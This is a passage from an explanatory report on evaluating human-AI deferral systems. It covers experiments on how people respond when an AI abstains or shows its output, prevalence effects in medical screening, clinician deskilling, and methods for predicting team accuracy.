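The published figures imply that the AI deferred about 17% of the test images and was right on about 79% of the rest. A replay using the hidden group's answers would then predict a team accuracy of 79.9%, very close to the 80.0% reported with the announced group's answers, so the assumption worked very well here.

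If the three groups were of similar size, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the announced and hidden groups is about plus or minus four points. The data are therefore compatible with the announcement raising performance by as much as the 3.5 points in the wildlife experiment, or lowering it by about 3 points. Hemmer and colleagues conclude that awareness of the deferral neither raised nor reduced performance, but an experiment of this size can't support so strong a claim.

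The task also made a change in behaviour less likely to show up. People got about 84% of these images right, compared with only about 60% of the wildlife photographs, so there were few doubtful images where a message could change their decision.

### Explanations for the response

The researchers offer several psychological explanations. None of the experiments set out to decide between them, but some of the published figures help.

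#### More effort

Bondi and colleagues recommend collecting response times to check their guess that people concentrate harder when they see the notice.

The notice may have raised accuracy by making people readier to say "animal" rather than by making them look harder. Suppose that, without the notice, people report an animal in 20 of 100 photographs that contain one and in 3 of 100 empty ones. With the notice, they report one in 31 and 7. Accuracy across all 200 photographs would rise from 58.5% to 62%, even if people only stopped dismissing faint shapes. This is plausible because the volunteers who labelled the original photographs mostly erred by overlooking animals. Separating the two explanations would require separate accuracy figures for photographs with animals and empty ones, but the paper splits its results only by whether the AI was right.

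Response times are a rough measure of clinicians' effort in the hospital experiment. The median time for the survey was 20 minutes in the group whose AI abstained and 19 minutes in the other group. The AI withheld its prediction in only three of each clinician's nine cases, so an extra 20 seconds on each of those would account for the whole difference. We see no sign that abstention made clinicians much slower, but a total for the entire survey could easily hide a modest change.

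#### Silence read as "absent"

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a hidden prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition. If they did, they should have diagnosed it less often both in patients who had it and in patients who didn't, which would produce more missed diagnoses and fewer false alarms. The results fit this pattern, as the rate of missed diagnoses rose by 7 percentage points and the rate of false alarms fell by 7.

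The treatment results fit this explanation less well. A clinician who had ruled out heart failure should also prescribe fewer unnecessary treatments for it, but the rate of unnecessary treatment barely changed (40% with no AI and 41% when the AI abstained). Clinicians seem to have become worse at telling who needed treatment, not just more reluctant to treat.

Participants had also passed a knowledge check on this point before seeing any hidden predictions. The check doesn't rule out the explanation, because people can define an abstention correctly and still be swayed by it minutes later. But it does suggest that a line in the instructions isn't enough to prevent the problem.

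#### Perceived difficulty

Clinicians rated cases as slightly harder after the AI abstained, and may then have deliberated too much or lost confidence. When they saw every prediction, their average difficulty rating was only 0.03 higher than with no AI.

A breakdown by experience counts against this as the main cause. Among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, the difficulty rating rose by 0.11 when the AI abstained, and missed treatments rose by 13 points. Among those who had used one, the rating rose by about as much (0.12), but missed treatments rose by only 2 points.

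This comparison is exploratory and shouldn't carry much weight. Only 37 of the clinicians whose AI abstained had used such a tool before, and clinicians with that experience were also older and more likely to be male and to be physicians. Missed diagnoses rose by 5 points in the experienced group and 8 in the other, a much smaller gap than for treatments. It is too early to conclude that the problem disappears once staff get used to the system.

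When the AI abstained, missed treatments rose by 11 points among physicians and by a similar 10 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who train for less time. Seeing a wrong prediction, however, lowered treatment accuracy by 18 points in the less-trained group, compared with 10 for physicians. People may therefore follow wrong predictions for different reasons than they undertreat when the prediction is missing.

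#### Visible conditions that come to mind first

There is no sign that clinicians diagnosed the visible conditions more often when another prediction was hidden, which we would expect if the visible conditions crowded out the hidden one. On the predictions that were always visible, the false positive rate for diagnosis was 12% whether or not the AI hid its other predictions, and the false negative rate was 10% or 11%.

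This is only weak evidence, because most of the always-visible predictions were for patients with no hidden predictions. The 41 shown next to a hidden prediction would be a better test, but the paper doesn't report them separately.

#### Confidence in one's own ability

Hemmer and colleagues attribute the better performance on deferred images to self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability to do a task. Participants who sorted deferred images rated their self-efficacy at about 5.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.6 in the human-alone group, and participants with higher ratings tended to be more accurate.

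But participants gave these ratings after they finished sorting, and people who have worked through 20 fairly clear images will naturally feel more capable than people who have struggled with harder ones. The analysis can show that self-efficacy and accuracy were correlated, but not which came first. Self-efficacy also can't explain a response to being told about the AI, since it was slightly higher in the hidden condition (5.37) than in the announced one (5.29).

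#### Separating the message from the difficulty of the case

In ordinary use, an AI abstains on unusual cases, so telling people that it abstained also hints that the case is unusual. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), a financial-advice experiment, separates the message from the hint. The AI advises one group on all eight of its decisions and another group on six of the eight. The two unadvised decisions are picked at random, so abstention doesn't depend on how hard a decision is. The advice is always correct, so the AI doesn't look better merely because it withheld bad advice.

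This experiment is a good way to test whether occasional abstention changes how people treat the advice they do get, an effect that replays ignore. It is less useful for checking the human term in a replay. The comparison group always receives advice, so on the two unadvised decisions the experiment compares h(abstain) with h(shown), not h(none). Participants also read that the AI would advise when its input was "judged to be beneficial", which encourages them to treat an abstention as meaningful even though it was random.

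### Why the results point in different directions

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. The table shows how accuracy changes when people learn that the AI has abstained.

| Experiment | Baseline | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bondi and colleagues, wildlife photographs | Silent abstention, mixed with other messages | +3.5 points |
| Hemmer and colleagues, everyday objects | Same set of images, no mention of an AI | +0.8 points (not significant) |
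| Jabbour and colleagues, diagnosis | No AI, always earlier in the survey | −2 points (not significant) |
| Jabbour and colleagues, treatment | No AI, always earlier in the survey | −7 points (not significant) |

The only significant change in accuracy is the one measured against silent abstention. These results could all be correct. If volunteers who know about an AI become careless when it abstains silently, announcing the deferral might only restore the accuracy they would have reached alone. The wildlife experiment would then show a benefit from the notice even if the unchanged-behaviour assumption held perfectly for announced abstention.

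The tasks also differ in what a person can do with the hint. Someone who learns that the AI had trouble with a photograph of grassland can search it again and may find an animal they missed. A clinician already has the X-ray, the laboratory results and the patient's history, and has to weigh several overlapping causes of breathlessness. Learning that the case is unusual gives the clinician no new information about the patient's symptoms, and a second look may only add doubt. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the direction of the results.

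The studies also differed in how many of the AI's predictions people could still see when it abstained. The wildlife notice and the announcement about everyday objects concerned a single decision per image, so when the AI withheld its answer, people saw no predictions at all. The clinicians could usually still see its predictions for the patient's other conditions. A hidden prediction stands out more beside two visible ones, and the visible ones may already seem to explain the symptoms.

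The Michigan ARDS strategy shares some features with each experiment. Its readers would be physicians, but the AI would withhold its answer on the only condition in question, and the dashboard would mark the X-ray as uncertain, so there is no strong reason to prefer one of the estimates over the others. If the evaluator applied the full range from the table, −7 to +3.5 points, to the 20.8% of X-rays that physicians would read, the team's gain over the AI alone would be between about two-thirds of a point and 2.8 points, instead of the 2.1 in the replay. That range covers only the change in behaviour, not the added uncertainty from having only about 86 deferred X-rays.

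## Changes in caseload, working conditions and skill

The experiments on abstention varied what people saw on one case at a time. A deferral rule in daily use also changes the whole worklist, including how many cases arrive, how hard they are and how many show the condition. These changes can alter a person's decisions even if that person ignores the individual abstentions.

### A shorter list with more disease on it

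Suppose a screening programme takes 10,000 mammograms, 60 of which show cancer. An AI clears the 8,000 that look safest, including four that show cancer, and radiologists read the other 2,000, which include the remaining 56. The share of cancers among the images they read has risen from 0.6% to 2.8%, and most of the obviously normal images have been removed.

Suppose also that radiologists working alone had found 39 of those 56 cancers (70%) and raised false alarms about 194 of the 1,944 healthy women (10%). A replay reuses these figures, but radiologists who now see cancer nearly five times as often may become more willing to call a woman back.

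Signal detection theory offers a simple model of this. Each mammogram looks more or less suspicious to the reader, who recalls the woman if the suspicion passes a threshold. If suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for healthy women and one for women with cancer, the recorded rates imply that the curves' centers are 1.8 standard deviations apart. The table shows what happens if readers lower their threshold by a third of a standard deviation.

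| On the 2,000 deferred mammograms | Old threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, out of 56 | 39 | 45 |
| Cancers missed | 17 | 11 |
| False alarms, out of 1,944 | 194 | 334 |
| Accuracy | 89% | 83% |

The replay would overestimate missed cancers and underestimate false alarms. It would also overestimate the whole programme's accuracy by 1.3 points.

Lowering the threshold may be correct, because the odds of cancer on the list have risen by a factor of 4.8. If the old threshold suited the old list, a reader who weighs misses against false alarms as before should lower it by (ln 4.8) ÷ 1.8, or about 0.87 standard deviations.

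Real deferral rules can give people a larger share of the rarer class. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three rules on chest X-rays, using a training set in which 3.2% of images showed a collapsed lung. When the rules deferred a tenth of the test images, they sent people between 38% and 48% of the images that showed a collapsed lung. If the condition was as common in the test images as in the training set, it appeared in 12% to 16% of the images people received.

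### How people respond when a condition becomes more common

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. They missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the displays contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, researchers have replicated this effect many times. More than half of the increase in misses came as the share of displays with a tool fell from 10% to 1%, the range in which a screening rule would probably operate.

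One objection is that people who rarely see a target get into the habit of answering "no" and sometimes press the button too soon. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argue that such misses are easy to reduce by letting people correct hasty answers. Radiologists can look again before they finish a report, so the laboratory figures might exaggerate the problem in hospitals.

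Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the effect in a working clinic. They added 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the normal workflow of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of the women on the list had cancer. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The false positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

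A lower threshold can't easily explain all of this. In the bell-curve model, lowering the threshold enough to cut misses from 30% to 12% would have raised false positives to about 42%. The laboratory readers therefore also seem to have been better at telling cancers from normal images, although this is uncertain with 50 images of each kind.

The Swedish study *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used 758 mammograms, half from women who received a cancer diagnosis within two years. In the original screening, radiologists had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and 6 of the 379 healthy women. New readers working through the set without AI recalled 81% of the women with cancer and 124 of the healthy women. The researchers suggest that the readers gradually noticed how common cancer was and adjusted without meaning to,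 and they expect AI triage to have a similar effect.

The threshold is again only part of the explanation. In the same model, a threshold shift that raised sensitivity from 61% to 81% would have produced false alarms for about 6% of healthy women, not 33%. The new readers also lacked earlier images and patient histories, and no real patient would have to return for tests because of their decisions. The set contained far more cancer than a deferral rule would normally leave. The study supports the direction of the effect, but a hospital shouldn't expect a change of this size.

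Pooling several people's answers doesn't remove the bias. In the image-labelling experiments in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), misses fell and false alarms rose as targets became more common, both for individuals and for groups. When most people make the same mistake on an image, a majority vote is more likely to be wrong than a single person's answer, so a replay that uses majority votes can still be biased.

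Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxies each as smooth or not smooth, using images that a deferral rule had selected. Some people saw a balanced set and others saw a set dominated by one class. People with an unbalanced set were less accurate on the common class, whichever class it was. Under the prevalence effect, they would have made more mistakes on the rare class.

Based on an exploratory analysis, Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants expected a fairly even mix and began to doubt themselves after a run of identical answers, as students do when several exam answers in a row are "B". Radiologists have no reason to expect an even mix, and they learn from biopsies whether some of their recalls were correct. That feedback may matter. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) examines the role of feedback in whether people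 overlook a rare category or stretch it to include doubtful cases. An evaluator can't assume that every workforce will respond to a richer list as radiologists do.

### Decisions in the clinic and in the laboratory

Evans and colleagues changed the setting as well as the prevalence. *The "laboratory" effect* (2008) shows that the setting may matter too. Nine experienced radiologists read mammograms in a laboratory, including some they had already read in the clinic. On average, they had performed significantly better in the clinic (p = 0.035), and their results there had varied less between readers.

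This seems to conflict with the lower miss rate that Evans and colleagues found in the laboratory. The conflict may be partly because the 2008 comparison considers sensitivity and specificity together, so extra false alarms can outweigh extra cancers found. Both laboratory sets also had a higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening, so neither study can separate the effect of the laboratory from that of prevalence.

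The source of the solo decisions therefore matters. The nine Michigan physicians were rating X-rays for research, and they might do better and differ less from one another with real patients. The British mammogram records used to test CoDoC don't have this problem because they came from actual screening.

### Fatigue and time per case

Fewer cases might leave people less tired, but the evidence is indirect. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings from Norwegian breast screening. Radiologists reported fewer positives, both true and false, later in a batch. Tiredness could cause this, but radiologists might also raise their threshold for reporting a positive after a long run of normal images. A deferral rule that shortened batches and removed normal images would change both their tiredness and their threshold.

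People may also get less practice if they read fewer cases. *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* compared 21 radiologists and found no significant difference in accuracy between those who read more than 5,000 mammograms a year and those who read fewer. But the odds ratio for sensitivity had a 95% confidence interval of 0.56 to 1.54, so a substantial effect in either direction is possible. Radiologists who choose to read fewer mammograms may also differ from those who read fewer because an AI takes over some of their cases.

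The effect on time per case depends on how the organisation plans the work. Suppose the 8,000 easy mammograms take 20 seconds each and the 2,000 deferred ones take 60. Removing the easy ones cuts the number of readings by 80%, but reading time falls by only 57%, from 78 hours to 33. If a manager schedules the deferred mammograms at the old average of 28 seconds each, radiologists will have less than half the time they need, whereas those who made the solo decisions used in the replay had enough time.

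### Detection rates after months of working with an AI

Colonoscopy provides the most direct evidence on skill, because hospitals routinely record how often endoscopists find an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI, and compared those from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

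*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that the 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before the AI was introduced (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

The study had no control group, so the review lists time trends, seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as other possible explanations. For example, if the centres tended to use the AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, detection in the remaining patients would fall even if nobody's skill had changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautioned against concluding that AI alone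 caused the decline.

Budzyń and his co-author Marcin Romańczyk replied in an interview published by The Hospitalist that the drop appeared in several centres and among most of the endoscopists, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. One unusual centre or a few careless doctors are therefore unlikely to have caused the drop, but a seasonal effect or a change in patients across all the centres still could have.

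Even if the AI caused the drop, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest in a letter about the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, that doctors practise a task less when a tool does it reliably, and give more attention to other parts of the job. Another letter cites evidence that people's eyes move less across the image when an AI is marking growths. Such a habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of ability, for instance with regular sessions without the AI. The distinction matters little for a replay, because the old solo decisions would be out of date in either case. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for proper trials.

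A Norwegian trial did not find the same drop. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
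|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. But the confidence interval for experienced endoscopists extends down to an odds ratio of 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28% to about 23%. The trial therefore can't rule out a drop nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI also didn't help this group find more growths, so they may never have relied on it much.

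Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped. Both results could be right if the effect fades once endoscopists stop using AI. People in a deferral system keep working alongside the AI, so their situation is closer to that of the Polish endoscopists. Yuichi Mori helped write both the Norwegian paper and the reply to critics of the Polish study.

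Pedersen and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline in the three years after AI was introduced. Endoscopists may have improved with experience over that time, which could hide a harmful effect of AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found better results among trainees who had learned with AI, but included only six endoscopists.

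All of these systems highlight growths while a doctor searches, so the evidence may not apply to systems that defer cases to a doctor. A radiologist who receives only deferred cases gets plenty of practice reading difficult images without help, but sees few ordinary ones for comparison. It is unclear whether the radiologist's skill would rise or fall.

### Why cases can't be replayed one at a time

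The notation h(none) and h(abstain) describes a decision by what the AI does on that case alone. This is enough only if the way the system handles other cases makes no difference. Statisticians call this assumption "no interference". Without it, the decision on case i has to be written as

hᵢ(z₁, z₂, …, zₙ),

where each z says what the AI does on one of the n cases. A replay uses hᵢ(none, none, …, none), the decision made when the person handled every case alone. The real team produces hᵢ under the full pattern of kept and deferred cases. With only 20 cases, there are already 1,048,576 such patterns, and the records contain one.

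Pesenti and colleagues challenge the usual assumption that human accuracy doesn't depend on the deferral policy. Suppose one rule defers 10% of mammograms to a radiologist and another defers those plus a further 20%. A replay of past decisions uses the same human decisions for the first 10% under both rules. But a radiologist might recall a woman if her mammogram is on the shorter list, where cancer is more common, and not if it is on the longer one.

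Randomly choosing which cases get AI doesn't rule out the effect of changes in skill if the same people handle cases with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues note that working with AI could have worsened endoscopists' performance in the control groups of colonoscopy trials. If endoscopists found adenomas in 28% of patients before a trial, and during it found them in 28% with AI and 22% without, the trial would show a six-point benefit even though patients who got AI were no better off than patients before the trial.

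### Which way the errors run

The effect on a replay depends on the change in working conditions and on the measure.

| Change under deferral | Likely error in the replay |
|---|---|
| The condition is more common, so people lower their threshold | Too pessimistic about misses, too optimistic about false alarms |
| People distrust a long run of the same answer | Too optimistic about the common class |
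| Solo decisions came from a laboratory, but the team works with real patients | Probably too pessimistic overall |
| People are less tired or have more time per case | Too pessimistic |
| The schedule allows too little time for hard cases | Too optimistic |
| Unaided performance declines over months | Too optimistic, increasingly so |

Several of these errors can occur together and cancel out on one measure but not on another. In the screening example, the lower threshold raised the number of cancers found from 39 to 45. Suppose that after several months radiologists became worse at recognising cancer, moving the two bell curves a third of a standard deviation closer together. They would again find 39 cancers, as the replay predicted, but would still raise 334 false alarms instead of 194. A hospital that checked only the number of cancers found would wrongly conclude that the replay had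 been accurate.

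## Strategies in which people see the AI's output

Many AI tools show their output to a person, who then makes the decision, so every decision in such a team is h(shown). Separate records of the person's solo decisions and the AI's outputs don't include what the person would have done after seeing those outputs. Solo decisions are a much worse substitute for h(shown) than for h(abstain), because the purpose of showing the output is to change some decisions.

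### Averaging two scores and showing one

A replay can score the Michigan strategy of averaging the physician's rating with the AI's because the average can be calculated from the recorded ratings. If the physician recorded a 2 and the AI a 6, the average is 4, which is below the cut-off of 4.5. But a physician who sees the AI's 6 before rating the X-ray might stay at 2, compromise on 4, or look again and settle on 7. The records don't indicate which of these responses is most likely.

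Even averaging works as predicted only if people keep giving the same ratings. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) note in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that people may exaggerate when a system will combine their assessment with an AI's. Suppose the physician's rating has a weight of 0.3 and the AI's has 0.7. If the physician rates an X-ray 6 and the AI rates it 3, the combined score is 3.9, which counts as "no ARDS". If the physician exaggerates and writes 8, the score is 4.5, which counts as ARDS.

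### Deferral that comes with advice

A system can defer a case to a person and still show them some of the AI's output, such as its best guess or the evidence it found. The person's decision is then h(shown), the one they make after seeing that output, so decisions people made alone can't be used to work out what the team would do.

*Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2025) describes a system of this kind for reports on spinal scans. A language model judges whether a report describes a narrowing at a given level of the spine. It passes its least certain answers to a person, along with a probability and its best reasons for and against the diagnosis. In a pilot study, 20 researchers with biomedical backgrounds, none of them spine specialists, judged the 30 most uncertain cases. All 20 were more accurate with the guidance than without it, and on average they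 did better than the model.

The participants answered each question alone first, and saw the guidance only if their answer differed from the model's. They could therefore tell from seeing the guidance that the model disagreed, and they had no chance to reconsider when they and the model gave the same wrong answer. In a hospital, the guidance would probably arrive with the case, before the clinician had formed an opinion, and the clinician might rely on it more. The pilot's results are encouraging, but they show how people responded when the guidance came after their own answer.

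#### Nine kinds of help for fact-checkers

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind want people to be able to check AI systems that outperform them overall. They had found in their replay that people could improve on the AI's judgments of sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. To test how much the form of the advice matters, they gave nine groups of online workers different parts of the AI's research on such sentences, while a tenth group worked without help. Each group had about 72 people.

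Only one kind of help made people significantly more accurate. Workers who saw the AI's search results and quotations from web pages, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% without help (p = 0.023). With nine kinds of help to compare, this p-value is fairly weak evidence.

On sentences the AI had judged correctly, the quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. On sentences it had misjudged, accuracy was 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without, so the quotations did no apparent harm. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided workers where it was wrong. Wrong predictions had similarly misled the clinicians studied by Jabbour and colleagues.

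The researchers then collected enough ratings from people who saw the quotations to take a majority vote on each sentence. Combining these votes on the low-confidence sentences with the AI's answers on the rest was 91.3% accurate, compared with 89.3% in the replay with unaided votes. But the unaided votes came from the first round of the study, and the workers were improving. In a later round, unaided workers were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%, and the combination of human and AI ratings was 90.3% accurate, apparently without the workers getting any help. Practice may therefore account for part of the two-point gain.

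In that later round, the quotations no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made people significantly less accurate. So a measurement of h(shown) can become outdated even if the AI and the task stay the same.

#### When a replay would wrongly reject deferral

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried a similar approach on questions about science, long documents, factual claims and deceptive behaviour. On the questions where the AI (OpenAI's GPT-5-mini) was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. People were right 28.4% of the time on their own and 38.3% with this help, while the AI was right 37.7% of the time.

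A replay that uses people's solo decisions would predict that deferring these questions to people lowers accuracy by 9.3 points. When people see the two suggestions, deferring makes almost no difference. Their accuracy is 0.6 points higher than the AI's, which is less than one question in a test set of 122. Seeing the suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI's own answer was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. People mostly accepted good suggestions and seldom caught bad ones, so they added little to what the AI could have done alone.

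Xu and colleagues also had the AI split each question into smaller ones and pass the uncertain parts to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but had no effect on questions about deception, so the effect of help on one task does not reliably predict its effect on another. The researchers suspect it did not help with deception because the smaller questions covered the topic of a conversation instead of whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

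### Accuracy alone and accuracy together

The separate accuracies of people and AI may give a rough forecast of how they do together. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues published in 2024, gives some support to this. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Teams tended to gain when people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. But this is a tendency across many experiments, and a particular team may not follow it.

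The meta-analysis also provides little evidence about deferral. Big Medium's summary of it, *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, reports that only three of the experiments divided tasks between people and AI according to their strengths.

#### ChatBench

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested the forecast question by question. The study took 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from a standard AI test and collected answers to each from people alone, an AI alone, and people who could chat with the AI. The AI was either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. In the main study, each of 650 online workers answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, earning ten cents for every correct answer.

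The AI's accuracy differed from that of people using it by an average of 21 percentage points when it had to answer with a single letter, as many tests require, and by 10 points when it could answer freely. Its accuracy when answering freely also poorly predicted which questions people would get right with its help, with a correlation of about 0.45. If people using the AI had matched its accuracy on every question, the correlation would have been around 0.9, even with so few answers per question.

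Chang and colleagues also fitted an equation that predicts joint accuracy on a question from the separate accuracies of people and the chatbot, the same information a replay has. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.63 with actual joint accuracy when people went straight to the chatbot, and 0.55 when they first tried the question alone. The separate accuracies therefore explain about 40% of the variation between questions in the first case and about 30% in the second.

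These errors could change a decision about which model to buy. When answering freely, GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama, but people using GPT-4o were only 5 to 9 points more accurate than people using Llama. An organisation that could run Llama, the smaller model, cheaply on its own computers might reasonably accept losing 5 points of accuracy but not 25.

One reason is that a chatbot's answer, unlike an AI's reading of an X-ray, depends on what the person types. ChatBench users often left out information or asked a slightly different question. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations that ended in a wrong answer even though GPT-4o, working alone, had answered the question correctly 50 times out of 50. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, and a wrong answer or no clear answer in the rest. So for a chatbot, separate records may lack both the relevant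 AI output and the person's response to it.

#### Members of the public with medical questions

A randomised trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford found a larger gap. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what condition might be responsible and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used one of three language models, and others used whatever they would normally use at home. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than the group without the models. The gap was smaller for choosing the right kind of care, which the models did in 56.3% of cases and people using them did in fewer than 44.2%.

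A forecast that assumed people would pass on the model's answer would have overestimated their accuracy at naming the condition by about 60 points. Both this trial and ChatBench used models from 2024, and newer chatbots may be better at asking for missing details. Both studies also assigned people problems to solve, and users with a real symptom might describe it more fully.

### Assuming how people will respond

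If nobody has measured h(shown), an evaluator can assume a rule for how people respond and combine it with the separate records. For a yes-or-no decision, suppose people never abandon an answer that the AI agrees with. Then

accuracy with the AI shown = solo accuracy + r × (share of cases where only the AI is right) − w × (share of cases where only the person is right),

where r is how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right and they were wrong, and w is how often they switch when it is wrong and they were right.

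In the Michigan study, physicians working alone were right on 80.8% of X-rays. The published averages imply that only the AI was right on about 13.5% and only the physician on about 9.6%. If physicians switched to the AI's answer in half of all disagreements, regardless of who was right, they would reach about 83%. If they switched 70% of the time when the AI was right and 30% when it was wrong, they would reach about 87%, as good as the best strategies in the replay. With those two rates reversed, they would fall to about 78%, worse than working alone, and the records are equally consistent with all three results.

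Helen Frazer and colleagues used assumed responses in a 2024 study of past mammograms from the screening programme in Victoria, Australia. They simulated five ways of adding an AI to the programme and examined automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even when it is wrong. Automation bias lowered performance when several readers judged each mammogram, but improved it for a single reader. This makes sense if the AI is better than a typical reader. Following it would then help a single reader on average, but several readers who all followed it would be less likely to catch one another's mistakes.

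A study like this needs only past solo decisions, the AI's outputs and reference labels. The readers in the records had not seen the AI's output, so the records cannot show whether the assumed responses to it were realistic. Brown and colleagues' simulated clinicians have the same limitation. The main use of such studies is to show which workflows' performance would drop most if people followed the AI too readily.

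### Measuring a response curve

Agarwal and colleagues measure how people respond to the AI's output instead of assuming it. Their AI gives each statement a probability x of being true, and they adjust these probabilities so that, for example, 70% of the statements marked 70% are true. They then measure V(x), the share of statements that people classify correctly after seeing the probability x.

An AI that decides alone will call a statement true if x is above 0.5 and false if it is below, so its accuracy is the larger of x and 1 − x. Given V(x), an evaluator can predict the accuracy of designs that nobody has tried:

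- If people decide every case and see the exact probability, accuracy is the average of V(x) over all cases.
- If the AI decides some cases, V(x) is replaced on those cases by the larger of x and 1 − x.
- If people see no individual predictions, they know only the average share of true statements, m, among the cases they receive. Their predicted accuracy is V(m).

The best design gives each case to whichever does better at that probability, provided that V has the right shape. (If the curve bends the wrong way, hiding some of the AI's information can be better.)

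All of this assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. A person who sees "70%" must be equally accurate whether this is the AI's exact estimate or the average for a group of statements with estimates of 50% and 90%. The assumption can hold even if people make less effort when the AI is confident, or put too much weight on their own opinion, as long as they do so in the same way under every design.

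#### A test on five designs

In July 2024, 1,501 online participants each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true, while seeing GPT-4o's probability that each was true. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as GPT-4o alone (73.3%), but not always on the same statements. When GPT-4o gave a probability of 50%, people were right about 62% of the time. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it.

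The researchers used the resulting curve to choose five designs and predict their accuracy. They listed the designs in a 2024 amendment to their analysis plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, and tested them that September on 2,000 new people.

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
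| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see no predictions | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people see the probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people see no predictions on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 points, and the curve correctly predicted which designs would do best. The two most accurate predictions were also the easiest to make. Based on the time people spent, the AI appears to have decided more than half of the statements in those designs, and its accuracy on those statements was already known.

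The predictions were less accurate for differences between designs. The curve predicted that showing people the AI's probability would raise their accuracy by 6.2 points when they decided every case, but the actual gain was 3.5. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that statements on which the AI is confident are also a little easier for people. The curve predicts people's accuracy without AI from their performance on statements where the AI gave a middling probability, so it would slightly underestimate that accuracy. A joint test of all five predictions gave a p-value of 0.010, so the errors are probably not all due to chance.

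The experiment also compares this method with forecasting from solo decisions, which people made without seeing the AI's predictions. In the second design, people saw 24%, 57% or 81%, depending on which of three bands the AI's estimate fell into. For the lowest band, the forecast accuracy was 61% from solo decisions and 73% from the curve, and the observed accuracy was 73%. For the highest band, the forecasts were 74% and 79%, and the observed accuracy was 78%. An evaluator using solo decisions would have underestimated accuracy in the lowest band by 12 points, presumably because seeing a low probability prompts people to recognise false statements that they would otherwise accept.

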